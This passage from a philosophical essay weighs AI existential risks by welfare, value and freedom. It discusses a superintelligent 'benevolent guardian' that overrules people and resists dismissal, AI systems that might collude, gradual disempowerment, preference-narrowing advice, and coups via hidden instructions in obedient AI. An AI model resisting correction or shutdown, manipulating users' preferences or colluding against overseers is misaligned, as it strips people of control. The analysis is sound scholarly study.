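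The limits on the AI's authority might disappear with the public's consent. If the AI does well in one area, Rost expects legislatures to give it authority over others, and in a crisis people may approve when it exceeds its mandate. The Roman republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days, once he had dealt with the crisis. But Roman dictators belonged to a society that could punish them for staying on, and a superintelligence might not have that reason to leave.

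Rost considers the objection that his standards predetermine the answer because they were designed for rulers and subjects with similar minds. He replies that they don't, since they give mixed results for existing institutions. This is only partly convincing, because a test can distinguish between courts and central banks and still rule out every superintelligence by definition. He also says that nobody has worked out what control over a far more capable agent would mean, so he is more open than Sparrow to the possibility of a solution.

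People may be able to control an agent they don't understand. A patient who can't follow her surgeon's reasoning can still find another surgeon, as long as she has some idea of how her treatment is going and her dismissal of the surgeon takes effect. Rost describes several ways to ensure that a superintelligence accepts correction, all of them problematic. The AI might value being open to correction, but we would first have to solve the alignment problem. Engineers might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do that at this level of ability. An AI too weak to resist would not be superintelligent. Rost also leaves open the possibility that an AI might reason its way to accepting human correction.

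If an AI stepped down only because it wanted to, Sparrow could say that people still depended on its goodwill. But slaves couldn't design their master's character, whereas people might design an AI's, which makes its goodwill harder to separate from their control. If they built an AI that reliably stepped down whenever they voted to dismiss it, its willingness to do so would be a check they had placed on its power. They also wouldn't have to settle in advance what the AI took their interests to be, which is one of Sparrow's worries. Nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that would do this reliably, but that is a technical problem and doesn't make the idea contradictory.

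Suppose people had such a veto and never used it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) leaves open whether a human veto over AI is good for anything besides protecting human welfare. It compares the problem with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of someone who stands ready to intervene in a man's action but never does. The man is still responsible for what he does, so it may seem that an unused power makes no difference. The republican answer is that it matters who caused the power to go unused. People who don't use the veto because they have examined the AI's decisions and approve of them remain in control. If the AI has kept them from learning anything that would make them object, they have a veto only formally.

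If people could really dismiss the AI, premise 4 would be false, but the AI would no longer be the benevolent guardian, which can overrule anyone. In Luck's example, people intent on conquest would dismiss the AI before they attacked. Requiring two votes a year apart might help, because the AI could then prevent a sudden atrocity but couldn't resist a lasting decision. The public would also have to keep control of the vote, since *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that a few people in control of such an AI would have unparalleled power.

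The AI's own freedom may matter too. *The Veto Variable* points out that a veto people can use at any time and for any reason is itself arbitrary power over the AI. If the AI is the kind of being that can be unfree, people with such a veto would be dominating it to protect their own freedom.

Power could also be divided among several AI systems, so that if one tried to oppress people, the others would stop it. Rost suggests that any workable proposal would need checks of this kind. But people's safety would then depend on the systems not joining forces. A small country between two rival empires may be safe because neither will let the other take it, but it has no say in what they do, and they might agree to divide it. Pettit also wants centres of power that check each other, such as independent courts, but in his republic the people uphold the constitution that keeps those centres separate.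 Dividing power among AIs would protect people's freedom only if the people kept a similar role.

### The verdict on the benevolent guardian

If freedom is non-domination, Sparrow is right that a benevolent guardian would leave people unfree. However good its character, it could overrule anyone and nobody could stop it. An AI aligned with humanity's interests can therefore still leave people unfree in this sense, and anyone who hopes for such a guardian should count this as a drawback.

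But this is not enough to show that we shouldn't want a benevolent superintelligence. Premise 1 is plausible if it means that freedom is worth wanting when other things are equal, but the conclusion requires freedom to outweigh everything the guardian would provide. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they see it as a threat rather than a promise.

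Suppose that a self-governing future is worth 100 if it avoids catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't, and that the probability of catastrophe is p. The guardian would prevent any catastrophe, but living under its power would lower the value of the future by d. The guardian is then better if

100 − d > 100 × (1 − p),

so d has to be less than 100p. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the guardian is better unless domination destroys at least a fifth of the future's value. Someone who sees freedom as a claim rather than one value among others can reject this calculation. She would object to installing the guardian without consent, however much safer it made people, and to binding later generations who never agreed.

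If we accept the calculation, d is probably much smaller for the guardian than for an ordinary master. Masters frighten, humiliate and abuse people, and these harms account for much of the horror of slavery. The guardian does none of this, but its subjects lose the ability to make a final decision about their common life, however wise they become. That loss is real, but it is hard to believe it is as bad as living under a dictatorship, and a modest reduction in the risk of extinction could make up for it.

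The argument is stronger against trying to build a benevolent superintelligence than against the superintelligence itself. In practice, people would have to give an AI irrevocable power before they could be sure how it would use that power. If an AI they could dismiss would protect them nearly as well, they would have no good reason to take that risk.

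## Dependence, paternalism and the people who control aligned AI

People could lose their freedom even to an AI they can dismiss. They might depend on it so much that they never dismiss it, or only a few of them might have the power to do so. Either could happen without a misaligned AI or an AI ruler, because the systems could do exactly what their users and owners ask.

The same systems could also make people much freer. For example, a woman might be too ill to travel and work long hours at a job she dislikes. If AI helped cure her, did her job and left her with a good income, she could study, travel or spend her days with her children. On Schmidt's view of freedom as ability, better health, more money and more time would all make her freer. The gains could be enormous. Goldstein and Salib note in *Liberalism Forever* that even 3% annual growth would make an economy more than 350 times larger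 in two centuries, and AI might speed growth up.

Someone who values freedom only as options could accept some losses in exchange for this. A loss is also less serious if people can undo it. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence over important decisions and will never have a realistic way to regain it. A city that lets AI drive its buses has given up some control, but it can hire drivers again next year.

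### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system trying to take it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But Kulveit and colleagues think the main reason is that these institutions can't function without human work. For example, a woman can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because she earns wages herself. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

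If AI systems could do almost every job better and more cheaply, a firm that insisted on human staff, or on having people check every decision, would lose customers to firms that didn't. Students would stop training for work they expected machines to take over. Most of the money that once went to workers would go to whoever owned the machines, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

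Governments have also depended on people. They needed taxpayers, which gave them a reason to educate their citizens, and soldiers and police officers, who could refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded mainly by oil need their citizens' taxes less and tend to be less answerable to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by taxes on AI profits. If AI also did the policing, even mass protests might achieve little.

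Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers to spread, so those that destroyed their followers tended to die out. If AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most of what people read, such ideologies could keep spreading no matter how badly people fared.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people's total income rises from 100 to 200 while the economy grows from 100 to 10,000, and AI systems direct the rest. People are twice as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen from 100% to 2%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence within the countries around them.

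In the absolute version, people also become poorer because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. This could end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand over the Earth in a way that kills everyone, though this is one person's guess.

If the state tries to keep the economy in order by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people will depend on it at a time when it no longer depends on them.

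This process mainly takes away collective self-government. In the relative version, people may have more options than ever. They may also have no master, since no single agent runs the economy and each AI may be faithfully following its owner's instructions. People are dominated when the state provides everyone's income and can stop paying a critic without fearing the consequences.

Much of the loss would remain reversible for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while hospitals, armies and tax offices still needed people, people would keep some leverage. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that the process would also weaken the mechanisms societies usually use to correct their mistakes. If it destroyed those mechanisms permanently, the loss would be existential.

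### Would markets and democracy adapt?

Goldstein and Salib think this story leaves out how democracies respond to pressure. Karl Marx saw that industry could push wages down and concentrate wealth, and he predicted a crisis. Instead, democracies built welfare states and wages rose. If AI put most people out of work, most voters would want redistribution. People would then still have money to spend, so companies would still make what people wanted.

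Human work might also keep its value after machines become better at it. Suppose an AI can spend an hour either earning $1,000 by designing medicines or doing accounts that would take a person ten hours. Its owner gains by keeping the AI on medicines and paying a person up to $100 an hour to do the accounts. Goldstein and Salib accept that wages would fall if AI ran out of more valuable things to do, or if people and machines competed for the same scarce resources.

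They also dispute the comparison with oil states. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite, described governments that live on income from abroad and need only a few citizens to collect it. If citizens own the AI, a government that taxes it depends on their cooperation, because they could refuse to pay or could shut production down.

Goldstein and Salib think voters could make a company share the proceeds of AI even if it owned all of it. They rely on selectorate theory, which explains what leaders do by how many supporters they need to stay in power. A dictator with a billion dollars who needs 50 generals can give each of them $20 million. A president with the same budget who needs 50 million voters has only $20 for each, so schools and roads are a cheaper way to win their support.

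These replies are stronger against the fear that people will be poor than against the fear that their votes will stop counting. Selectorate theory explains how a leader treats the people she needs, but not why she would still need 50 million voters if 50 engineers could keep her in office.

The two arguments about ownership also conflict. If a majority can easily take over an AI company, its owners can't protect anyone by threatening to switch the machines off. And a government that has taken the company over owns the source of its income, as an oil state does. Goldstein and Salib point to Norway, whose government controls much of the country's great oil wealth and still answers to voters. But Norway's judges, soldiers and police officers are people who might disobey a prime minister who cancelled an election, and an automated police force would remove that protection.

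Goldstein and Salib defend democracy using a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In the model, the rich promise to share their wealth when the poor threaten to revolt, but the poor know that the rich may break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because the vote is hard to take back. *Position* (2026) proposes a "token tax" on AI and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens. Such a law could help, but like the promise of the rich, it would last only as long as someone could make the government keep it.

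If democracies let AI systems vote, anyone with enough money could create millions of voters who agreed with them. Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting AI's share of the vote, or excluding systems that act for a particular person. Competition between countries may be harder to deal with. A country that kept people in its ministries and army might fall behind one that replaced them with AI, so even a public that saw the danger might hesitate to act.

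Goldstein and Salib show that gradual disempowerment isn't inevitable and that democracies have good ways to keep people prosperous. Whether people would also keep governing themselves depends on who could enforce an election result.

### Advice that changes what people want

AI could also weaken people's control over their own lives. A system aligned with its user's wishes helps her get what she wants, but its advice may change what she wants. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that such systems will gradually reduce people's agency, meaning their ability to choose and pursue goals in the future without anyone dominating them. People with simple, predictable goals are easier to satisfy, so a system that aims to satisfy people will tend to make their goals simpler.

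Mitelut and colleagues use simulations to illustrate the problem. A simulated person repeatedly picks one of four options at random, each with an average reward of 1. An AI watches 10,000 choices and keeps a running estimate of each option's value, giving recent results the most weight. The table shows how often the AI rated each option highest, averaged over ten runs.

| Reward if the option succeeds | Chance of success | How often it looked best |
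|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 23% |
| 4 | 25% | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 31% |
| 100 | 1% | 18% |

The person has no reason to prefer any of these options, so an unbiased adviser would favour each of them 25% of the time. The AI favours some more often than others because a recent run of good or bad luck distorts its estimates of the riskier options.

In the next simulation, the value the person places on each option drifts at random, as people's tastes do, and she keeps choosing all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that suggests the option it expects her to value most, and the suggestion slightly raises how much she values that option. This effect is only 1/200 as strong as the random drift, but by the end she chooses the same option almost every time.

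Such a small push can matter because its effects add up. If a value moves up or down by 1 at random 10,000 times, most of the moves cancel out and it typically ends about 100 from where it started. If 10,000 nudges of 1/200 all go the same way, they add 50, half that distance. In the simulation, the effect also grows because the AI recommends an option more often as its value rises. When Mitelut and colleagues set a firm limit on how far the AI could change an option's value, the person's choices stayed more varied.

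This shows that an AI could narrow people's choices without deceiving them or seeking power, but not that real systems will. The model leaves out boredom, distrust of bad advice and friends who recommend something else. The AI in the model doesn't take any option away, so on Schmidt's view the person is as free to choose the other three as before. She also collects more reward than she would without the AI, which a welfare-based account could count as an improvement. But she may have lost self-government, because her preferences changed in a way she neither noticed nor controlled.

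In an online discussion of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, a commenter objected that people value having several good options and choosing among them by their own reasoning, so an AI that learned human values would protect this. The reply was that agency needs priority over other goals because human values are flexible enough for an AI to erode. The objection seems right about an AI aligned with people's long-term interests. It doesn't apply to an AI that serves only their present wishes, since someone asking which film to watch isn't thinking about what her tastes will be in ten years.

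Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to treat any loss of agency as a separate harm, and to use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a first guide to what to protect. They also think that AI systems will increasingly have to check for such losses, because people often can't tell when they are losing control. But a person who lets an AI decide how much independence she needs gives up some of her independence by doing so.

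*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence about existing AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe falsehoods, adopt value judgements that weren't their own or act against their values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

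Some users repeatedly asked the assistant what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent its messages word for word. Others later regretted sending messages it had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind, so training AI to please users could make the problem worse. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user did next.

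Losing a skill does not always reduce agency. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Losing a skill is worse when people need it to judge an AI's advice. A patient who can't read a scan can ask another doctor, but if every doctor has left scans to AI for thirty years, the AI's mistakes may go unnoticed. People could relearn the skill from books and old records, so the loss would be slow to repair but probably not permanent. Such dependence would become an existential catastrophe only if it spread to nearly everyone and left them unable to see any reason to change.

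### Machines that enforce values

The philosophers Price and Vold consider AI with better morals than ours. People often treat each other and other animals badly, so it would be dangerous to give a powerful AI our own standards of behaviour. But an AI with higher standards might stop us from doing things we take for granted, such as favouring our own group. Price and Vold call this the "destination problem" and ask whether people want to live in a "well-curated moral zoo" whose fences they may not even notice.

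Paternalism, strictly speaking, means interfering with someone for their own good. An AI that refuses to sell a man more whisky is paternalistic, while one that stops him from hiring only his cousins is protecting other people. Price and Vold accept that losing a freedom can be progress, and give as examples the freedoms to keep slaves, put children to work in factories and smoke in restaurants.

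When democracies ban smoking in restaurants, however, people can argue about the ban beforehand and repeal it afterwards. AI could impose limits even without a guardian's power to overrule everyone. If the same few systems drafted most contracts, allocated hospital beds and screened job applications, it would be hard to do anything they refused to help with, even if it was legal. People would lose some options, and they would also lose self-government if they couldn't find out what the limits were or change them.

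Such limits would be most dangerous if they made a moral mistake permanent, as locking in the values of 1700 would have done with slavery. An AI with better morals would avoid such mistakes, but people might be unable to tell whether its morals were better or just different. As long as people can revise the AI's rules, their disagreements with it are ordinary politics. If they can't, the rules are locked in and people have permanently lost self-government, even if the rules are good.

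### AI that obeys only a few people

A small group could end self-government much faster, because obedient AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal can bring a ruler down. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report on how people might use AI to seize power, names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try. It warns that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

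*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several routes to this kind of power. An insider could hide instructions in the AI that runs an army, or hackers could take control of it. A country or company with a temporary lead could make it permanent by filing huge numbers of patents, influencing regulation or seizing sources of power that nobody has yet used.

Once engineers know how to make AI obey its owner, the danger from disobedient systems may largely pass. But somebody could abuse even a perfectly obedient system for as long as it exists, because a good owner can change his mind or hand the system over to a worse one. If the chance of a successful takeover were 1% a year, the chance over a century would be about 63%. Laws could limit who may use the AI and for what purpose, but the AI would still help an owner who broke them. People without comparable AI would then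 have to stop him.

Developers could instead build AI that refuses to help anyone overthrow the constitution. This works only if a would-be dictator can't remove the refusal, but if nobody can change it, any mistake in how the AI understands the constitution becomes permanent. Requiring several branches of government to agree on changes would reduce both dangers. Governments could also spread AI widely, so that no one's system could defeat everyone else's. That works only if no new system can overpower all the older ones together, and it would give criminals and terrorists access to dangerous tools.

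Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path from advanced AI in a liberal democracy to permanent rule by one group. Such rule would require an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No such institution has ever existed, and elections, individual rights and the separation of powers make it harder for one to arise. They add that technology may give ordinary citizens access to powerful weapons, which would give governments more reason to fear their citizens.

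Every past ruler needed human helpers, so the historical record is less reassuring than it looks. If a president defies a court, soldiers and officials have to decide whom to obey. If AI systems that obey the president had replaced those soldiers and officials, the court's ruling would have no effect. Cheap weapons would be a poor substitute for this check, since a citizen who could threaten a government with an engineered disease could also kill millions of people. Institutions could still make a takeover much harder if courts, legislatures and local governments all had capable AI of their own before any army became automated.

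The danger exists even without a sudden coup. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, but still finds it plausible that several harms from AI could combine into an existential catastrophe. For instance, unemployment might leave workers unable to strike while surveillance identified protesters and disinformation made people doubt honest news. A democracy might not survive all of these together, even if it could recover from any one of them.

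Rulers with obedient AI would dominate everyone else, even if they left people many options. Whether this loss of freedom was existential would depend on how far their power reached and how long it lasted. Many past dictatorships ended when the ruler died or lost a war, but better medicine might keep a ruler alive for centuries. A dictatorship in one country would have neighbours that might defeat or outlast it, and people elsewhere would remain free. A worldwide dictatorship would have no outside rivals, so people could lose their freedom for good even though every AI did what its owner wanted.

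Such a dictatorship could also make the slower losses permanent. People who rely on AI for their income, skills or opinions can still change course as long as they can vote out a government and make it leave.

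## How each account ranks the risks from AI

People who agree on every fact about the six cases can still rank them differently. The table compares the accounts' rankings. The welfare-based account has two columns because counting only people alive now gives very different results from counting everyone who could ever live.

| Case | Present lives | Future lives | Value | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
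| Sudden extinction | Terrible, since eight billion people lose decades each | Far worse still, since all later lives are lost too | Total loss, since nothing of worth follows | Terrible for the victims, but nobody is left unfree |
| Flourishing successors | As bad as sudden extinction, since the same people die | Possibly a gain, if the successors are numerous and happy | Small or near-total loss, depending on whether value needs humans | As bad for the victims as sudden extinction |
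| Comfortable captivity | Good, since people live long and well | Depends on how many happy beings the AI creates | Probably a large loss, since the AI's aims shape the future | Very bad, since everyone has a master for good |
| AI-backed dictatorship | Depends on how the rulers treat people | Very good or worse than extinction, depending on the subjects' lives | Probably a large loss, if the rulers' values are permanent | Very bad, since a few people are everyone else's masters |
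| Benevolent guardian | Very good, since it protects people | Very good, if it helps people spread safely | Good, unless it fixes a mediocre future in place | Bad, but much less so than a dictatorship |
| Modest future | Good, unless AI could have made lives much longer | Huge loss, since most possible lives never begin | Huge loss on a linear view, little on an easygoing one | No loss, since people govern themselves |

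Someone who counts only present lives should worry most about the two cases in which AI kills everyone. On the total view, sudden extinction ranks first, unless a dictatorship would fill the galaxy with miserable subjects. Someone with a value-based account must judge each future by what it would contain, and may find a permanent regime with bad values almost as bad as extinction. On a freedom-based account, captivity and dictatorship are the outcomes to fear, and there is nothing wrong with the modest future.

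Each account ranks outcomes by how bad they would be, but people deciding what to work on also need to know how likely each outcome is and whether they can do anything about it.

### Surviving and flourishing

In *Supplement*, MacAskill (2026) offers a simple model, developed with the economist Philip Trammell, for people who want to maximise the value of the long-term future. In the model, the expected value of the future is S × F. S, for surviving, is the chance of reaching 2100 without an event that guarantees a future of almost no value. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

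Suppose S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, which MacAskill says is close to his own view. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as it could feasibly be, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Even raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

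Perfect survival adds (1 − S) × F and perfect flourishing adds S × (1 − F), so perfect flourishing adds more whenever S is greater than F.

| S | F | Perfect survival adds | Perfect flourishing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.045 |

An easygoing liberal, who rejects the argument that near-best futures are a narrow target, might put F at 0.9. Someone who expects AI to destroy almost everything of value might put S at 0.05. Both should give priority to survival. Forethought, which published MacAskill's essays, accepts in its summary *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that the argument for prioritising flourishing fails for people who think doom is very likely.

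MacAskill and Trammell give another reason to think that preventing catastrophe is less valuable than it looks. If people only just avert a catastrophe, their world is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. But if we learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our help, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, and the expected F falls to 1.9%. Saving the world is then worth only about a fifth as much as it would be with the average F of 10%.

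### Can anyone improve the long-term future?

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that even an enormous problem is a poor thing to work on if nobody can make progress on it. A company can work on AI safety by itself, but protecting the rights of digital minds or deciding who owns other star systems would need laws and probably treaties. Some people would oppose those laws out of self-interest. Many of the decisions are also so far off that work done now may prove irrelevant, and future AI systems may do it better.

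MacAskill and Trammell reply that preventing an AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago, including to them, and that years of research and new organisations changed this. They guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so these factors roughly cancel out. They conclude that the two kinds of work deserve at least comparable priority.

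Their estimates put the problem of flourishing at between 1.9 and 9,801 times the size of the problem of survival. At the least favourable end of each range, work on flourishing is about a fifth as valuable as work on survival, and at the most favourable end it is almost 100,000 times as valuable. The model is useful for showing what the answer depends on, but its results vary too widely to settle where people should put their effort.

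### How the scale is set

MacAskill and Trammell set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. If people discovered that the best feasible future was ten times as good as they had thought, while the future they expected stayed the same, F would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and perfect flourishing would go from 36 to 396 times as valuable as perfect survival. The extra value would be real, but the discovery would give people no new way to reach it. The high value of the best feasible future is a reason to work on flourishing only if people can get closer to that future.

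In this model, humanity "survives" if it avoids any event that guarantees a future with a value within 0.1 percentage points of zero. On a linear view, happy people living on one planet would achieve far less than 0.1% of the value that was possible. An event that made such a future permanent would therefore count as a failure to survive, even though billions of people went on living. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that their definition counts some AI takeovers and human coups as failed survival and others as poor flourishing. They find this unintuitive but say they couldn't find a better way to divide them.

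The model also assumes that F is positive. If we should expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness, making survival more likely does harm. The model covers only one part of morality. MacAskill doesn't discuss whether a great future has to come about in a just or legitimate way, which is what many defenders of freedom care about most. He says that special duties to people alive now generally favour work on survival.

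### When extinction and dictatorship change places

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of account can reverse a decision. A government can afford only one of two projects. A safety project would lower the chance of sudden extinction by one percentage point. An anti-coup project, which would stop anyone from using obedient AI to take over the state, would lower the chance of a permanent dictatorship by two points. The dictatorship's subjects would be fairly content, and its rulers would settle other planets but never allow their values to change.

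The table measures each loss from 0 to 100 and multiplies it by the reduction in risk.

| Account | Loss from extinction | Loss from dictatorship | Safety project saves | Anti-coup project saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present lives | 100 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Future lives | 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Value | 100 | 90 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Freedom | 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The anti-coup project is better whenever the dictatorship is more than half as bad as extinction. If life under the dictatorship were worse than not existing, the loss of future welfare could be well above 100, and the total view would also favour preventing the dictatorship.

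The freedom row is the hardest to fill in. Extinction takes away every option that living people have, while dictatorship subjects each new generation to a ruler's power. Someone who, like Schmidt, wants to promote freedom across all future people might rate extinction as the greater loss, but those who think of freedom as a claim might refuse to score either outcome.

### What risk surveys ask

To make such choices, a government would need separate probabilities for extinction, captivity and dictatorship. The best-known survey of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts, doesn't provide them. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists editions of the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the survey's most quoted question, researchers estimate how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

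In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered this question, and their answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts collected answers for the newest edition in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. The median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies.

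Portfolio rightly warns that these estimates cover more than extinction. Two researchers could both answer 10%, even if she thinks there is a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of captivity, and he thinks the reverse. If only present lives matter and the captives would live well, her beliefs imply nine times as much danger as his.

Because of the word "similarly", researchers also have to make a moral judgement about whether captivity is as severe as extinction. Suppose two of them agree that there is a 3% chance of extinction and a 12% chance of comfortable captivity. One who cares about freedom might answer 15%, while one who thinks the captives would be fine might answer 3%. It is also unclear whether an AI-backed dictatorship counts, since humans would still be in charge.

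Small changes in wording also affect the answers. In the 2022 edition, the median answer to the general question was 5%, but it was 10% for a narrower question about humans failing to control AI. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, though different researchers answered each question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises how the survey frames its question.

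Other studies have used the same wording. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI language models the question, and the median answer was 10%. When he asked for the most likely cause, 88% of the answers were loss of control over AI, and almost none were malicious use. He doesn't regard these as independent judgements, since the models were probably trained on published surveys. The question also doesn't distinguish between people dying and people living under AI rule.

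Public debate often mixes the outcomes in the same way. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano's warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people might survive. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger referred specifically to human extinction, and put the chance of AI causing it within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

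Other surveys cover outcomes that are easier to tell apart. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and experienced forecasters about an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports. That question leaves out disempowerment in which people stay alive. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks separately and put the centralisation of power among the five likely to do the most severe harm by 2030. But the study defined a catastrophe by examples such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so it doesn't measure the loss of freedom either.

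None of these figures can be used directly as S in MacAskill and Trammell's model. A takeover by AIs that went on to create a wonderful future would disempower humanity but count as survival in the model. A survey with separate questions about extinction, rule by AI and rule by a few people would let readers apply their own account of how bad each is.

### How much freedom is a longer life worth?

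Bostrom's comparison of an early launch with no launch at all can also account for a loss of freedom. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses quality weights to represent a better life, and they can equally represent a life that is worse because people have lost their freedom.

Let q be the quality of a year after the launch, where a year of life today counts as 1. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, the launch is worthwhile when

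(1 − x) × 1,400 × q > 40.

With no risk of death, q only has to be above 40/1,400, or about 3%. Even if a year under the AI's rule were worth only eleven days of a person's life now, 1,400 such years would be better than 40 free ones. The table shows how the minimum q changes with the risk of death and the length of life after the launch.

| Chance that the launch kills everyone | 1,400 more years | 1,400 more years, discounted at 3% a year | 60 more years |
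|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 56% | 67% |
| 20% | 4% | 70% | 83% |
| 50% | 6% | 112% | 133% |

With discounting, losing just under half the quality of life cancels the gain, even if the launch carries no risk of death. At a 50% risk of death, still with discounting, life under the AI would have to be better than life today to compensate.

Many defenders of freedom would reject the calculation whatever numbers it used. A quality weight measures how good a year is for the person who lives it, and comfortable captives may think their years are very good. On Pettit's account, neither their contentment nor another thousand years of comfort would reduce their master's power over them.

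The calculation also treats freedom as something people can give up in exchange for other benefits. If freedom is a claim, a person might be allowed to make that trade for herself, but nobody else may make it for her, and a launch would decide for everyone at once. John Stuart Mill went further in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that a person can't freely sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that entitles him to make his own choices.

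This doesn't mean freedom is worth more than any amount of life. A prisoner can sensibly prefer forty years in prison to execution without accepting that his jailers would have been entitled to lock him up if they had also cured his heart disease.

### Speed or delay

Several groups called for slower AI development in 2026. In July, more than 1,250 AI researchers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to slow progress deliberately, as quoted in ACS's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would ban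 superintelligence and pause advanced AI until the United States had a regulator for it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters in which 68% supported the proposal.

If only the lives of people alive today count, each year of delay means deaths that superintelligence might have prevented. About 62 million people die in a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would have saved them all, a one-year pause saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If a year of research removes a tenth of the risk, the pause is worthwhile when the risk is 20%, because it lowers the risk by two points, but not when the risk is 5%, because it lowers it by only half a point.

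This makes short pauses look better than they do in Bostrom's models, which assume that 1 in 40 people dies each year. That is a reasonable average over a lifetime, but it is about three times the present death rate, so the models overstate the loss of life in the first few years of waiting. During a longer wait, the death rate would rise as the people alive now grow old.

On the total view, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a very long delay in building superintelligence. But a permanent ban could prevent almost as many future lives as extinction would, because humanity might need superintelligence to settle other stars or to survive other dangers.

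On a value-based account, the benefit of a pause depends largely on what people do with the extra time. MacAskill includes slowing the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, among the ways to keep humanity's options open. A pause would help if people used it to agree on how to treat digital minds or prevent coups, but it would achieve little if they faced the same decisions ten years later with no better understanding.

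Someone who cares about freedom has reason to support a pause that gives the public a say in whether anyone builds superintelligence. As Common Dreams describes it, the proposed ban applies to systems that surpass human cognition and can resist shutdown. It would therefore rule out the benevolent guardian, but perhaps not a superintelligence that people could always shut down.

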